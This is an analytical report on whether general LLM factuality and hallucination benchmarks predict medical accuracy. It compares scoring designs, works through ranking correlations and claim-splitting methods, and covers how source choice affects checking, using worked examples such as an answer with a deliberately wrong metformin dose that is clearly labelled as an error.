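GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. Out of every 100 questions, it therefore failed to get 61 fully right, and it gave wrong answers to 81% of those, or about 49.4. Its index was about 39 − 49.4 = −10.4. Claude 4.1 Opus had a published accuracy of 36% and a published index of 4.8, so it gave 36 − 4.8 = 31.2 wrong answers per 100 questions.

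| Per 100 questions | GPT-5 (high) | Claude 4.1 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 39 | 36 |
| Incorrect | 49.4 | 31.2 |
| Partially correct or not attempted | 11.6 | 32.8 |
| Hallucination rate | 81% | 49% |
| Omniscience Index | −10.4 | 4.8 |

GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and 49.4% incorrectly, while Claude answered 36% correctly and 31.2% incorrectly. Ranking by accuracy alone would put GPT-5 first, but Claude scores higher if each wrong answer loses more than about a sixth of the point that a right answer earns.

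The size of the penalty reflects a judgment about how bad errors are. The Omniscience Index sets it at 1, so one wrong answer cancels one right answer. A model that never answered would score 0 and place fourth among the 36 models tested. With a penalty of 9, Claude would score about −245 and GPT-5 about −406, and never answering would be by far the best strategy. Someone using these models for medical questions might well want a penalty above 1, but no single penalty suits both a wrong dose and a wrong date.

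### The leading scores in late 2025

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives FACTS Grounding new judge models and combines it with three other tests, which cover questions about images, short questions that models answer from memory, and short questions that they answer with web search. A model's overall FACTS score is the average of its scores on the four tests.

| Benchmark | Highest score | Model | Date |
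|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 55.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | September 2025 |
| AA-Omniscience | 4.8 | Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 |
| FACTS Grounding, new judges | 74.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | December 2025 |
| FACTS, from memory | 76.4 | Gemini 3 Pro | December 2025 |
| FACTS, with web search | 83.8 | Gemini 3 Pro | December 2025 |
| FACTS, average of four tests | 68.8 | Gemini 3 Pro | December 2025 |

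Developers have since released newer models, so the table is a poor guide to which model is best now. The scores are also on different scales, so readers cannot use them to judge whether one benchmark is harder than another.

Scores on the individual tests in the FACTS suite are more informative than the average. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9% on faithfulness to a document and 30.7% on answering questions from memory, while OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% and 57.1%. Yet their averages across the suite are nearly the same, at 50.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 52.0 for o3. A hospital that wants a model to summarize its records would learn more from the faithfulness score than from the average.

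### Scoring one answer about metformin

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what metformin does and how to start taking it. The following answer contains a deliberate error:

> Metformin is a common first drug for type 2 diabetes. It has been on sale in the United States since 1995. It reduces the amount of glucose that the liver releases. It comes as a tablet to take with food. The usual starting dose is 5,000 mg once a day. Nausea and diarrhea are common at first. On its own, metformin rarely causes low blood sugar. Long-term use can lower vitamin B12.

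The answer gives a dose of 5,000 mg, which is ten times the correct dose of 500 mg and well above the daily maximum. It also fails to list severe kidney disease as a contraindication (a condition that rules out a drug).

The answer contains ten claims, nine of them true, if "tablet" and "with food" are counted separately, and so are nausea and diarrhea. The table shows how three of the designs would score this answer and three variants of it, assuming the reference source contains all the correct information. AA-Omniscience cannot grade a long answer, so the last column shows the points the model would get for giving the same dose in reply to a short question about the starting dose.

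| Version of the answer | FActScore | FACTS Grounding | AA-Omniscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose, no kidney warning | 0.90 | Fail | −1 |
| Wrong dose, kidney warning added | 0.91 | Fail | −1 |
| Right dose, no kidney warning | 1.00 | Pass | +1 |
| Right dose, no kidney warning, wrong year of sale | 0.90 | Fail | +1 |

The original answer gets a high FActScore, 0.90, even though its advice could put someone in hospital. A wrong year of sale lowers the score as much as a wrong dose. The model could also raise the score to 0.95 by adding ten true claims about the drug's history, without correcting the dose.

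The original answer fails FACTS Grounding, as it should, but so does the answer whose only false statement is the year. AA-Omniscience detects the wrong dose only if one of its questions is about that dose.

All three give full marks to the answer in the third row, although it could seriously harm a reader with severe kidney disease. Adding a short question about which patients should avoid metformin may not solve this. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found, with other facts, that a model can answer the short question correctly and still not get the fact right in a longer answer.

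### What the scores leave out

Splitting an answer into facts can remove the conditions that make them true. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) applied FActScore's splitting method to medical answers. From a sentence saying that doctors might recommend a specialist if certain tests were uncommon, the method extracted "They may recommend that you see a specialist", without the condition. In three answers that the researchers checked by hand, 17 of the 75 extracted claims had lost a condition or qualifier. Similarly, "metformin is suitable if your kidneys work well" could become "metformin is suitable", which is false for some readers. Short-question benchmarks avoid this problem by choosing questions whose answers need no conditions.

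Most designs can detect a wrong dose or threshold, but they do not measure how much the error matters. For a number such as 500, SimpleQA Verified typically accepts answers within about 1%. If the correct starting dose is 500 mg, answers of 510 mg and 5,000 mg would be equally wrong, even though the extra 10 mg would make no practical difference. A small numerical error can also have large consequences. The old diabetes threshold of 7.8 is only 11% above the current one, but using it would leave someone with a reading of 7.5 undiagnosed.

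The scores also don't reflect the strength of the evidence. A claim counts as supported if it appears in the source, whether it rests on several large trials or one small study. TruthfulQA comes closest to an exception, because its graders can give a statement a truth score between 0 and 1, but the main results reduce this to true or false. Benchmark designers also tend to remove disputed questions. Haas and colleagues dropped those where sources gave conflicting answers, which would exclude questions about the disputed threshold for impaired fasting glucose. A benchmark without such questions can't reward an answer for explaining the disagreement, as a good medical answer would.

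Medical advice changes, but SimpleQA only includes questions whose answers stay the same. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the FACTS suite does not cover fast-changing information. AA-Omniscience draws on recent sources, and its designers can generate new questions, but fewer than 2% of the original questions depended on information first published in 2025. Wei and colleagues mention another general benchmark, FreshQA, that does test fast-changing knowledge.

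Hallucination benchmarks may not count outdated advice as an error. Bang and colleagues define hallucination as output that is inconsistent with a model's training data or with the text it receives. If a model repeats the old diabetes threshold it learned from old web pages, the answer is wrong but not a hallucination by their definition. A model could therefore have a low hallucination rate on a test that uses this definition and still give outdated medical advice.

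The image test in the FACTS suite checks for omissions using a human-written list of essential facts for each question. The published threshold for passing is half of those facts, so an answer could miss the most important one and still pass. In *DOCLENS*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) developed a measure for medical text called claim recall, the share of claims in a reference text that also appear in the model's answer. If the reference for the metformin question consisted of the ten correct claims and the kidney warning, the original answer would score 9 out of 11, or 0.82. Correcting the dose would raise the score to 0.91, and it would reach 1.00 only if the warning were also added.

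None of these scoring rules accounts for the severity of an error. FActScore and SAFE give every fact the same weight, and an answer fails FACTS Grounding if it contains any unsupported claim. The Omniscience Index deducts the same amount for every wrong answer. Under claim recall, leaving out the kidney warning lowers the score no more than leaving out the year of sale. Weighting errors by severity would require someone with medical knowledge to judge the harm each could do.

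### What general benchmarks do well

General benchmarks are good at detecting whether a model makes up an answer when it does not know one. This also matters in medicine, where inventing a dose is usually worse than admitting ignorance. Before AA-Omniscience, a hospital comparing GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus on accuracy alone could have missed a large difference in how often they gave wrong answers.

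General factuality benchmarks also use far more questions than most medical tests. With 6,000 questions, the margin of error on an accuracy of 39% is about 1.2 percentage points. The study of psychiatric triage by Weilnhammer and colleagues had only 28 emergencies per model, which gives a margin of roughly 9 points on a score of 94%. Large sets are practical because short factual answers are easy to grade. Keeping questions private makes it harder for developers to train on them. About half of the questions in the FACTS tests are private, as are 90% of those in AA-Omniscience.

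General benchmarks also include medical questions. TruthfulQA has one about coughing and heart attacks, which concerns a belief that could kill someone, and AA-Omniscience reports health scores separately. But a health question may not test the knowledge needed to give good advice. For example, one question in AA-Omniscience is how many arteries cross the pelvic brim in adult men, and a model could answer it correctly and still get a patient's dose wrong.

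Despite these gaps, the models with the best general scores may also handle doses, conditions and warnings best, so a general score could still help someone choose a medical chatbot. To check, researchers have to test the same models on both general and medical questions and compare the rankings.

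## Testing whether general scores carry over to medicine

If general scores carried over to medicine, the models with the highest general scores would also make the fewest factual errors in medical text, and a hospital could choose a model from a general ranking without paying for a test of medical factuality.

### Measuring the agreement between two rankings

The usual measure of how well two rankings agree is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. It is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. For n models without ties:

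ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a model's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. Suppose five models have these invented scores:

| Model | General score | Rank | Medical score | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 1 | 81 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 66 | 2 | 84 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 58 | 3 | 75 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 51 | 4 | 60 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 45 | 5 | 68 | 4 | 1 |

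The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The general ranking is a useful guide here even though it puts the wrong model first, because a hospital that chose A instead of B would lose only three points. If the medical ranking were D, C, A, B, E, the sum would be 18 and ρ would be 0.1, and the general ranking would be almost useless.

Five models are too few to prove much, because ρ would reach 0.8 or more about 7% of the time even if the medical ranking were random. Adding several very weak models raises ρ, because almost any test separates weak models from strong ones, but hospitals usually choose among strong ones.

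### What the published scores show

AA-Omniscience tested the same models on health and five other domains, deducting a point for each wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues found that Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. They conclude that applications needing specialized knowledge require domain-specific evaluation.

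Having different leaders is weak evidence for that conclusion, since the rankings in the table above also have different leaders. Grok 4, the best model in health, answered 39% of all questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 64%, which gives an overall index of about 0. A score of exactly 0 would have placed fourth of 36, so Grok 4 was also close to the top overall.

A rank correlation would measure how well models' overall ranking predicts their ranking on health, but Jackson and colleagues show the domain scores only as a color chart, without numbers. Rerunning the public questions would not help much. Overall scores on the public and private questions of the updated benchmark correlate at 0.991 across 86 models, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, but the original public set has only 600 questions. If a sixth of them are about health, the margin of error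 on a model's health accuracy is about 10 percentage points either way, and Jackson and colleagues advise against using the public set for single domains.

Another approach is to pair a general benchmark with a separate medical one. MedFact contains 2,116 Chinese medical texts, half of which have a single factual error. He et al. scored models on deciding whether each text had an error and locating any error. Three of those models also have an average score on the general FACTS suite. The figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro comes from Alshahrani and Behzad (2026), in *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI*.

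| Model | FACTS average | Locating errors, F1 | Locating errors with step-by-step reasoning, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 0.601 | 0.622 |
| o3 | 52.0 | 0.646 | 0.679 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4 | 0.612 | 0.618 |

With the ordinary prompt, the rank correlation (ρ) between FACTS and MedFact is −0.5. With a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, it is +0.5, because the two Gemini models swap places. A comparison of three models with such similar medical scores cannot show whether general scores carry over to medicine.

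Alshahrani and Behzad also give general and medical image scores for 14 models, which yield a ρ of about 0.3. This figure isn't reliable either, because at least one of the two scores is an estimate for 11 of the models.

### A new subject or a new task

Grok 4's results suggest that a test's task matters as well as its subject. Grok 4 led AA-Omniscience in health, but its F1 for locating errors in MedFact was only 0.248, and with step-by-step reasoning it came last, at 0.189. Its F1 for deciding whether a text contained an error was higher, at 0.695, but flagging every text would have scored 0.67. Recalling a medical fact is a different task from finding a false statement in a paragraph. A gap this large is still odd, so Grok 4 may also have described the errors in a way that the judge model did not accept.

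Cao and Peng (2026), in *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination Across 5 Modalities*, report enough numbers to separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the task. They gave ten models 1,000 questions about five types of medical image. A quarter were ordinary, and the rest contained a trap: an image that did not match the question, a false assumption, or an explicit false claim about the patient.

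The models rank almost the same on chest X-rays as on electrocardiograms (ρ = 0.98). Their rankings on ordinary questions and on questions with an explicit false claim agree much less (ρ ≈ 0.52). Among the four models with the best overall scores, ρ is −0.4, and Qwen3-VL 4B drops from first to last. However, four models are very few, and Cao and Peng found no statistically significant difference between them.

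All of these questions are medical, so the study does not compare general scores with medical ones. But its results suggest that model rankings carry over more easily to a new subject than to a new kind of task. A general benchmark of short factual questions may therefore predict how well a model recalls medical facts, but not whether it will correct a patient who has misunderstood a diagnosis.

Data for a direct test may soon exist. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists two medical tests that the company runs outside its general index: HealthBench, which grades health conversations, and MLCR-AA, which tests reasoning over long medical records. Researchers could calculate ρ from models that have both a medical score and an AA-Omniscience score.

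### General capability and factual reliability

Many public rankings measure general capability, such as coding and solving science problems, rather than factual accuracy, and are a poor guide to reliability. Jackson and colleagues compared their AA-Omniscience results with a general capability score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the index but gave many wrong answers on AA-Omniscience. Llama 3.1 405B did well on AA-Omniscience, although many other tests placed it below the leading models.

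Newer models show a similar mismatch. In the capability index that Artificial Analysis (2026) published on October 27, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 50, behind five other models. Yet Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on the updated AA-Omniscience, at 4%. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the index, so the two rankings should agree to some extent.

This evidence is about capability, not the general tests of factual accuracy that the premise concerns. It is a good reason to prefer a factuality ranking to a capability ranking, but it does not show that the general factuality ranking fails in medicine.

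### Training one model on two kinds of material

Comparing different models doesn't show what caused the difference between them. By testing three versions of Qwen2.5-32B, a general model, He and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison. One was the original, and other developers had made the remaining two by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. They trained one version on 1,000 general reasoning examples and the other on 1,000 medical questions with answers.

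| Version | Deciding whether there is an error, F1 | Locating the error, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.599 | 0.444 |
| Tuned on general reasoning | 0.594 | 0.311 |
| Tuned on medical questions | 0.635 | 0.508 |

The general tuning barely affected the model's ability to notice an error but made it much worse at locating one. He and colleagues attribute this to a lack of medical knowledge. Making the models reason for longer did not make up for that lack. The score for locating errors rose only to 0.332 in the general version and fell to 0.493 in the medical one.

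This is the best evidence here that improvement outside medicine need not bring improvement within it. But He and colleagues tested only one version of each kind, and the two training sets may have differed in more than subject. General reasoning is also different from general factual accuracy. They did not include a version tuned on facts about history and law, which would have been a better test of the premise.

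In the same study, medical experts attributed 76% of DeepSeek-R1's errors to insufficient medical knowledge, which included relying on outdated guidelines and confusing related conditions or drugs. This is further evidence that general scores may not carry over to medicine, although they could still reflect medical knowledge indirectly.

### General models against medical ones

In 2025, Kim and colleagues found that models trained for medicine made more errors than general ones, the opposite of what we would expect if medical knowledge matters so much. They compared seven general and four medical models on tasks involving medical reasoning and finding biomedical information. Alshahrani and Behzad report that the median share of answers free of hallucination was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. The published test statistic implies that if each general model is paired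 with each medical one, the general model did better in 27 of the 28 pairs.

Kim and colleagues also had physicians examine the remaining hallucinations, and the physicians traced 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or timing rather than to gaps in knowledge. The tasks differed from those in MedFact and the categories overlap, so this result does not necessarily contradict the 76% in MedFact. For example, when a model recommends a drug before the test that should come first, the error may come from missing knowledge of the guideline or from a failure to apply it.

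Cao and Peng found a similar gap in November 2026 between general and medical image models of the same size. Among models with 7 billion parameters, the general LLaVA-1.5 answered 40.3% of the questions correctly and the medical LLaVA-Med answered 7.5%. Among models with 4 billion, the general Qwen3-VL scored 64.2% and the medical MedGemma scored 27.0%. The general model did better on every type of image.

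Most of the gap between Qwen3-VL and MedGemma came from questions with a false assumption. Qwen3-VL led by 72 percentage points on these (74.8% to 2.4%) and by 14 on ordinary questions (64.8% to 51.2%). Cao and Peng suggest that medical fine-tuning may help a model retain knowledge but not its resistance to misleading questions. However, Qwen2-VL 2B, an older and smaller general model, also scored 51.2% on ordinary questions and 10.8% on those with a false assumption, so medical training is not the only possible cause.

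A weakness of these comparisons is that the medical and general models often started from different base models. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), for example, reports a hallucination rate of 21% for the general Llama-3.1-8B and 45% to 57% for three medical models with 7 billion parameters. But two of the medical models started from Llama and Llama 2, which are older than Llama 3.1, so the gap may reflect progress in general models rather than harm from medical training. To find out what medical training does, researchers need to compare a medical model with its own base model. He and colleagues did this and found that the medical training helped.

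The label "medical" is a poor guide to how well a model will do. Of the three medical models in the main MedFact ranking, XiaoYi had the best F1 for locating errors, at 0.676, while HuatuoGPT-o1-7B and II-Medical-8B were near the bottom, at 0.215 and 0.291. The two weak models are small, as their names indicate. He and colleagues work for the company that makes XiaoYi, so an independent group should repeat the comparison. More recently, Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that a model from the medical AI company OpenEvidence got every question right on MedQA, a test based on medical licensing exams.

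Medicine may need its own tests even if it doesn't need its own models. If general models turned out to be better at every medical task, a hospital would still need a medical test to find this out and to choose among them, unless their general scores already ranked them correctly. The results from Kim and colleagues give some reason to think that broad ability helps in medicine, which counts against the second premise. But they compared two groups of models and did not report whether the general models with the best general scores also made the fewest medical errors.

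### Supplying documents instead of training

A model can also get medical knowledge through retrieval, which gives it relevant documents along with the question instead of changing the model as fine-tuning does. A general model with good documents may therefore do well in medicine without any medical training.

He et al. gave DeepSeek-R1 the three most relevant texts from a collection of 6,405 that medical professionals had checked. Its F1 for locating errors rose from 0.605 to 0.682, close to the human average of 0.701. This gain is probably inflated, because the test texts came from the same collection and the model may sometimes have received a correct version of the text it was checking. With documents from medical journals and guidelines instead, the score rose only to 0.622.

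*MedHallu* (2025), a set of 10,000 medical questions with false answers for models to detect, found that general models can outperform medically tuned ones when they receive the relevant knowledge. Clinical retrieval tools beat general models in NOHARM, a benchmark that weighs medical advice by the harm it could do.

Retrieval makes general scores harder to apply. Because AA-Omniscience tests only the knowledge stored in a model, two medical products built on the same model would have the same score, even if one searched current guidelines and the other searched old web pages. A buyer needs to test the whole product with the documents it will use.

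### Using general scores to make a shortlist

There is too little evidence to say how closely general factuality scores match medical accuracy. The scores probably separate strong models from weak ones, which is enough for a first screening, but are unreliable for choosing among the top models. A hospital that picked only the overall winner on AA-Omniscience in 2025 would have missed Grok 4, the best model in health, but a shortlist of the top five would very probably have included it. Grok 4's poor result on MedFact shows why the hospital should next use a medical test that resembles its own task.

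The hospital should consider accuracy as well as hallucination rate when it shortlists models. A model that answers few questions correctly can still get a very low hallucination rate by declining almost every question it cannot answer. In September 2026 the model with the lowest rate in the AA-Omniscience ranking by Jackson and colleagues was MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, at 1%.

A general score cannot show how often a model makes dangerous medical errors, even if it ranks models perfectly by how rarely they make them. Suppose three models give dangerous advice in 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3% of their answers. If the rates were 5%, 10% and 15% instead, the ranking would be the same, but the best model would give dangerous advice in 50 of every 1,000 answers instead of one.

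Even the better of two systems may not be safe enough. *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* (Diaz, 2026) describes a *Nature* study in which Google's health agent did better than Gemini on personal health tasks, but 17% of summaries had safety gaps. To estimate such a rate, someone with medical knowledge has to check answers to realistic medical questions. Even if a hospital found no dangerous errors in the first 300 answers, it could conclude only that the true rate was probably below 1%.

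## Splitting an answer into claims and choosing the sources to check them against

A checker usually looks for dangerous errors in a long answer by dividing it into claims and comparing each one with a reference source. A bad split can turn sound advice into false statements or hide a dangerous error, and an unsuitable source can make true claims look false.

### How splitting damages medical advice

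Min and colleagues designed FActScore's text-splitting method for biographies. "Michael Collins was a pilot" is true or false whoever reads it, but whether medical advice is right often depends on the reader. Splitting "Take ibuprofen if you are not pregnant" into claims can drop the condition and leave "take ibuprofen", which can harm the baby if the reader is late in pregnancy.

Huang and colleagues describe several other ways splitting can fail. Some claims only express sympathy or report a conversation, such as "I spoke with your doctor", so no reference source could confirm them. Others are orders, such as "Keep the splint on", or contain words like "it" and "these" that mean little outside the original text. Splitting can also turn a condition into a statement of fact. From a sentence beginning "If the tests are rare or uncommon", a model following FActScore's instructions extracted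 the claim "The tests are rare".

Suppose a chatbot gives this answer to someone with back pain:

> I'm sorry your back hurts. If you are not pregnant, you can take ibuprofen for it. Take it with food. If the pain lasts more than a few weeks, see a doctor.

The table shows how FActScore and MedScore, Huang and colleagues' method for medical answers, would probably split it, based on their published examples.

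| Sentence | FActScore | MedScore |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | "The speaker is sorry"; "Your back hurts" | No claim |
| Ibuprofen | "You are not pregnant"; "You can take ibuprofen" | "Taking ibuprofen is helpful for people with back pain who are not pregnant" |
| Food | "Take it with food" | "Taking ibuprofen with food is helpful" |
| Doctor | "The pain lasts more than a few weeks"; "See a doctor" | "Seeing a doctor is helpful for people whose back pain lasts more than a few weeks" |

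Suppose the reference source supports all the advice in the answer, and the checker marks any claim it cannot confirm as false. The checker confirms three of the seven claims in FActScore's split (taking ibuprofen, taking it with food and seeing a doctor), so the answer scores 3/7, or 0.43, although nothing in it is wrong. With MedScore's split, it scores 3/3. The next table adds two worse versions of the answer.

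| Advice on ibuprofen | Score with FActScore's split | Score with MedScore's split |
|---|---|---|
| "If you are not pregnant, you can take ibuprofen" | 3/7 = 0.43 | 3/3 = 1.00 |
| "You can take ibuprofen" | 3/6 = 0.50 | 3/3 = 1.00 |
| "If you are pregnant, you can take ibuprofen" | 3/7 = 0.43 | 2/3 = 0.67 |

With FActScore's split, the safe advice and its dangerous opposite get the same score, and the answer that leaves out the warning gets a higher one. MedScore's split keeps the condition in the claim, so the checker can detect the dangerous opposite, but the answer with no warning still gets a perfect score. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that no method of this kind can measure missing information.

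### How MedScore keeps the condition, and how well it works

MedScore gives a language model one sentence at a time, along with the surrounding text, instructions and eight worked examples. The model must keep each fact together with its conditions, leave out personal stories, replace vague words, and turn opinions and orders into statements that a source could confirm. The sentence about rare tests yields the claim "If the tests are rare or uncommon, seeing a specialist is helpful."

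Huang and colleagues tested this on 300 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified doctors reply. A language model first rewrote each doctor's reply in plainer, more sympathetic words, with instructions not to add medical advice. The researchers compared MedScore with FActScore's splitting method and with VeriScore, which tries to extract only verifiable claims.

| | FActScore | MedScore | VeriScore |
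|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per answer | 28.6 | 13.6 | 3.9 |
| Answers with no claims extracted | 0% | 0% | 14.7% |
| Claims from three answers checked by hand | 75 | 39 | 10 |
| Valid claims among these | 14 (18.7%) | 28 (71.8%) | 9 (90%) |
| Claims that lost a condition or qualifier | 17 | 4 | 0 |

MedScore produced twice as many valid claims as FActScore from about half as many claims in total. VeriScore had the highest share of valid claims but found only nine, so a checker using it would not examine most of the advice.

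The hand-checked figures are rough because they come from only three answers and two of the researchers did the checking themselves. Huang and colleagues also developed MedScore on this dataset. They then tried it on answers from Yahoo! Answers that they had not used in development. MedScore extracted no claims from 10.1% of these answers, compared with 53.7% for VeriScore. Some of those answers contained nothing to extract, such as one that consisted of the word "powder".

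MedScore can still omit an essential part of a claim. One Yahoo user advised someone with a fever to bathe in lukewarm water with rubbing alcohol. MedScore split this into two claims, one of which was "Rubbing alcohol can be added to lukewarm water," which leaves out that the bath was meant to treat a fever. That claim is true, but the advice is dangerous because the body can absorb the alcohol through the skin and lungs.

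The phrase "is helpful" causes a similar problem. Ibuprofen may well relieve a pregnant woman's back pain, so a checker that reads the phrase literally could accept that it is helpful for her. The 0.67 in the earlier table holds only if the checker takes "helpful" to mean "advisable". A safer instruction would be to keep the treatment, dose, purpose and type of patient in one claim, and to ask whether the treatment is both safe and effective for that patient. However, longer claims are harder to grade, because one wrong detail makes the whole claim false.

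### The same answers against different sources

Huang and colleagues also checked the rewritten doctors' replies against four sources. With MedScore's claims, the average share that the checker accepted was:

| Source | Claims accepted |
|---|---|
| What GPT-4o knows | 70.5% |
| What OpenBioLLM, a medical model, knows | 95.1% |
| The doctor's original reply | 93.4% |
| Passages from medical literature | 63.0% |

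The answers were the same each time, so the spread of 32 points comes entirely from the checking. OpenBioLLM's figure is too high because the model accepted most invalid claims as well as valid ones. The figure for medical literature is probably too low because searches often found no relevant passage, and the checker then marked true claims as false. Checking claims against the doctor's original reply is a good way to judge whether the rewriting changed the doctor's meaning, but not whether the doctor was right.

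No source is suitable for every claim, and each has typical weaknesses.

| Source | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Settled general facts | Little detail on new research or individual patients |
| Web search | Recent or unusual claims | Results change, and some come from businesses selling treatments |
| Clinical guidelines | What doctors should do in common situations | They differ between countries and go out of date |
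| Journal articles | Detailed evidence | One study can be wrong, and many claims need several |
| The patient's record | Pregnancy, allergies, test results, current drugs | No evidence on whether a treatment works |

Many claims about a particular patient need two sources. Checking "metformin is suitable for you" requires a guideline that explains how well the kidneys must work and a record that shows how well this patient's kidneys work. He et al. mention VeriFact, a test that checks text against health records, but a record alone would not supply the rule about metformin.

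Huang and colleagues included Wikipedia in their medical collection but removed it after searches returned the plots of medical films and television series. In *FActBench*, Afzal, Vladika and Matthes (2025) measured more directly what Wikipedia can confirm. They had six language models summarize medical papers for specialists and for lay readers, and answer the same questions with and without supplied excerpts. People with a medical background then rated 80 of the texts for accuracy on a scale of 1 to 100.

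The table compares their average ratings with the results of three automatic methods. One used only Wikipedia. The other two checked each claim against the source document (for answers from memory, the excerpts the model had not seen) and then looked up unsupported claims in Wikipedia. Both used a large language model, and the stricter one also required a smaller model to agree.

| Task | Wikipedia only | Document, then Wikipedia | The same, with two models agreeing | Experts |
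|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries for specialists | 54.8 | 96.9 | 83.5 | 84.0 |
| Summaries for lay readers | 52.5 | 97.6 | 88.9 | 88.7 |
| Answers from excerpts | 38.4 | 100.0 | 83.0 | 87.3 |
| Answers from memory | 71.3 | 88.2 | 31.3 | 62.7 |

When the models worked from a document, checking against Wikipedia alone gave scores 29 to 49 points below the experts' ratings, as expected, since research papers contain many details that an encyclopedia leaves out. The strict method came close to the experts on these three tasks, but its score was only half of theirs for answers from memory, the task most like a patient asking a chatbot a question. Matching averages are also limited evidence, because a method could reach the experts' average while disagreeing with them about which texts are bad.

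Adding Wikipedia to the source document raised some scores far more than others. For GPT-4o mini's specialist summaries, the large model's score rose from 95.8 to 96.8. For its answers from excerpts, the large model's score rose from 25.4 to 97.3, while the smaller model's rose only from 77.7 to 78.2. The rise to 97.3 is hard to believe, because GPT-4o mini scored 19.4 on the same task in the Wikipedia-only test. If the document supports 25.4% of claims and Wikipedia supports 19.4%, the two together can support at most 44.8%, so something else about the procedure must have differed. FActScore normally penalizes answers with fewer than ten claims, which may have lowered the Wikipedia-only score.

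Adding sources until one seems to support a claim also raises the risk of accepting false claims. Suppose a checker mistakenly finds support for 5% of false claims in any one source. If it searches five sources and accepts a claim that any of them seems to support, it will accept about 23% of false claims, assuming the mistakes are independent.

### Relevance and authority

An authoritative document is of little use for checking a claim it doesn't address. In the MedFact retrieval test, closely matched texts raised DeepSeek-R1's F1 for locating errors from 0.605 to 0.682, but authoritative medical literature raised it only to 0.622. The precision and recall behind these scores show why, and we can convert them into approximate counts because 1,058 of the MedFact texts contain an error.

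| Documents supplied | Precision | Recall | Errors located | Wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.504 | 0.758 | 802 | 791 |
| Closely matched | 0.611 | 0.771 | 816 | 519 |
| Authoritative | 0.556 | 0.707 | 748 | 598 |

The authoritative documents prevented 193 wrong flags, but the model also located 54 fewer errors than it did with no documents. XiaoYi, the medical model, showed the same pattern, with recall falling from 0.702 to 0.680. He and colleagues suggest that loosely related documents make a model more likely to accept a claim that the documents do not confirm.

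The gain from the matched texts is probably inflated, but the loss of recall with authoritative documents matters in practice for any hospital that connects a chatbot to a library of guidelines. Before trusting the scores, its staff should check a sample of claims to see how often the retrieved passage addresses the claim at all.

### Outdated, retracted, foreign and missing evidence

A relevant source can still lead to the wrong verdict if it is out of date, as guidelines that give the old diabetes threshold of 7.8 mmol/L now are. Such errors are hard to detect, He and colleagues note, because the text remains plausible. To avoid them, a checker can search for a newer version of any guideline before using it, and date the claim if the answer has changed over time.

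Retracted papers also stay in circulation. Voices for Vaccines' *Are vaccines so large they cause autism?* gives the example of Brian Hooker's reanalysis, which linked the MMR vaccine to autism. The journal retracted it, but the film *Vaxxed* circulated for much longer than the paper did. Journal databases often keep a retracted paper's abstract and attach a notice, so a program that copies only the abstract will miss the retraction. A retraction removes one piece of support for a claim without proving the opposite, so the checker has to rely on the remaining evidence.

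Some claims are true in one country and false in another. Doctors in Germany prescribe metamizole for pain, but it is not approved in the United States, where regulators withdrew it in the 1970s because it can, rarely, cause a dangerous loss of white blood cells. A fact-checker therefore can't judge the claim "Metamizole is an approved painkiller" without knowing which country it refers to. He et al. caution that results from MedFact, which reflects China's healthcare system, may not apply elsewhere.

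A checker that can only label claims true or false cannot record that the answer is unknown. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o judge claims using only what it had learned in training, they told it to answer "False" if it was unable to verify one. "False" therefore covered claims that the evidence contradicts, claims that nobody has studied, and claims about things the model had not learned. A chatbot that correctly told a patient "we don't know whether this supplement helps" could score lower than one that made a confident guess.

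### The CDC page on vaccines and autism

The CDC published a rewritten page on vaccines and autism on November 19, 2025, according to *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* (2025). The agency changed its answer to a much-studied question without any decisive new study. It had previously said that studies show "no link" between childhood vaccines and autism, according to National Memo's *Kennedy Violates Agreement On CDC Vaccine Guidance, Putting Millions At Risk* (2025). Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime opponent of vaccines, told *The New York Times* he had personally ordered the change. POZ reports that the CDC's own group on developmental disabilities had no say in it.

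The November version, CDC's *Autism and Vaccines*, said that the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" was not evidence-based. Yet the old heading, which made the same statement, remained on the page with an asterisk. A footnote explained that the CDC had kept the heading because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. An automatic checker could therefore find support for the statement in the heading and a rejection a few lines away.

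The evidence differs by vaccine, and much of the confusion comes from treating all vaccines alike. For MMR, the CDC acknowledges that government-commissioned reviews found no association with autism and rated the strength of this evidence as high. *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that a study of more than 650,000 Danish children found autism was no more likely in those who had received MMR, and that a 2025 World Health Organization review also found that vaccines do not cause autism.

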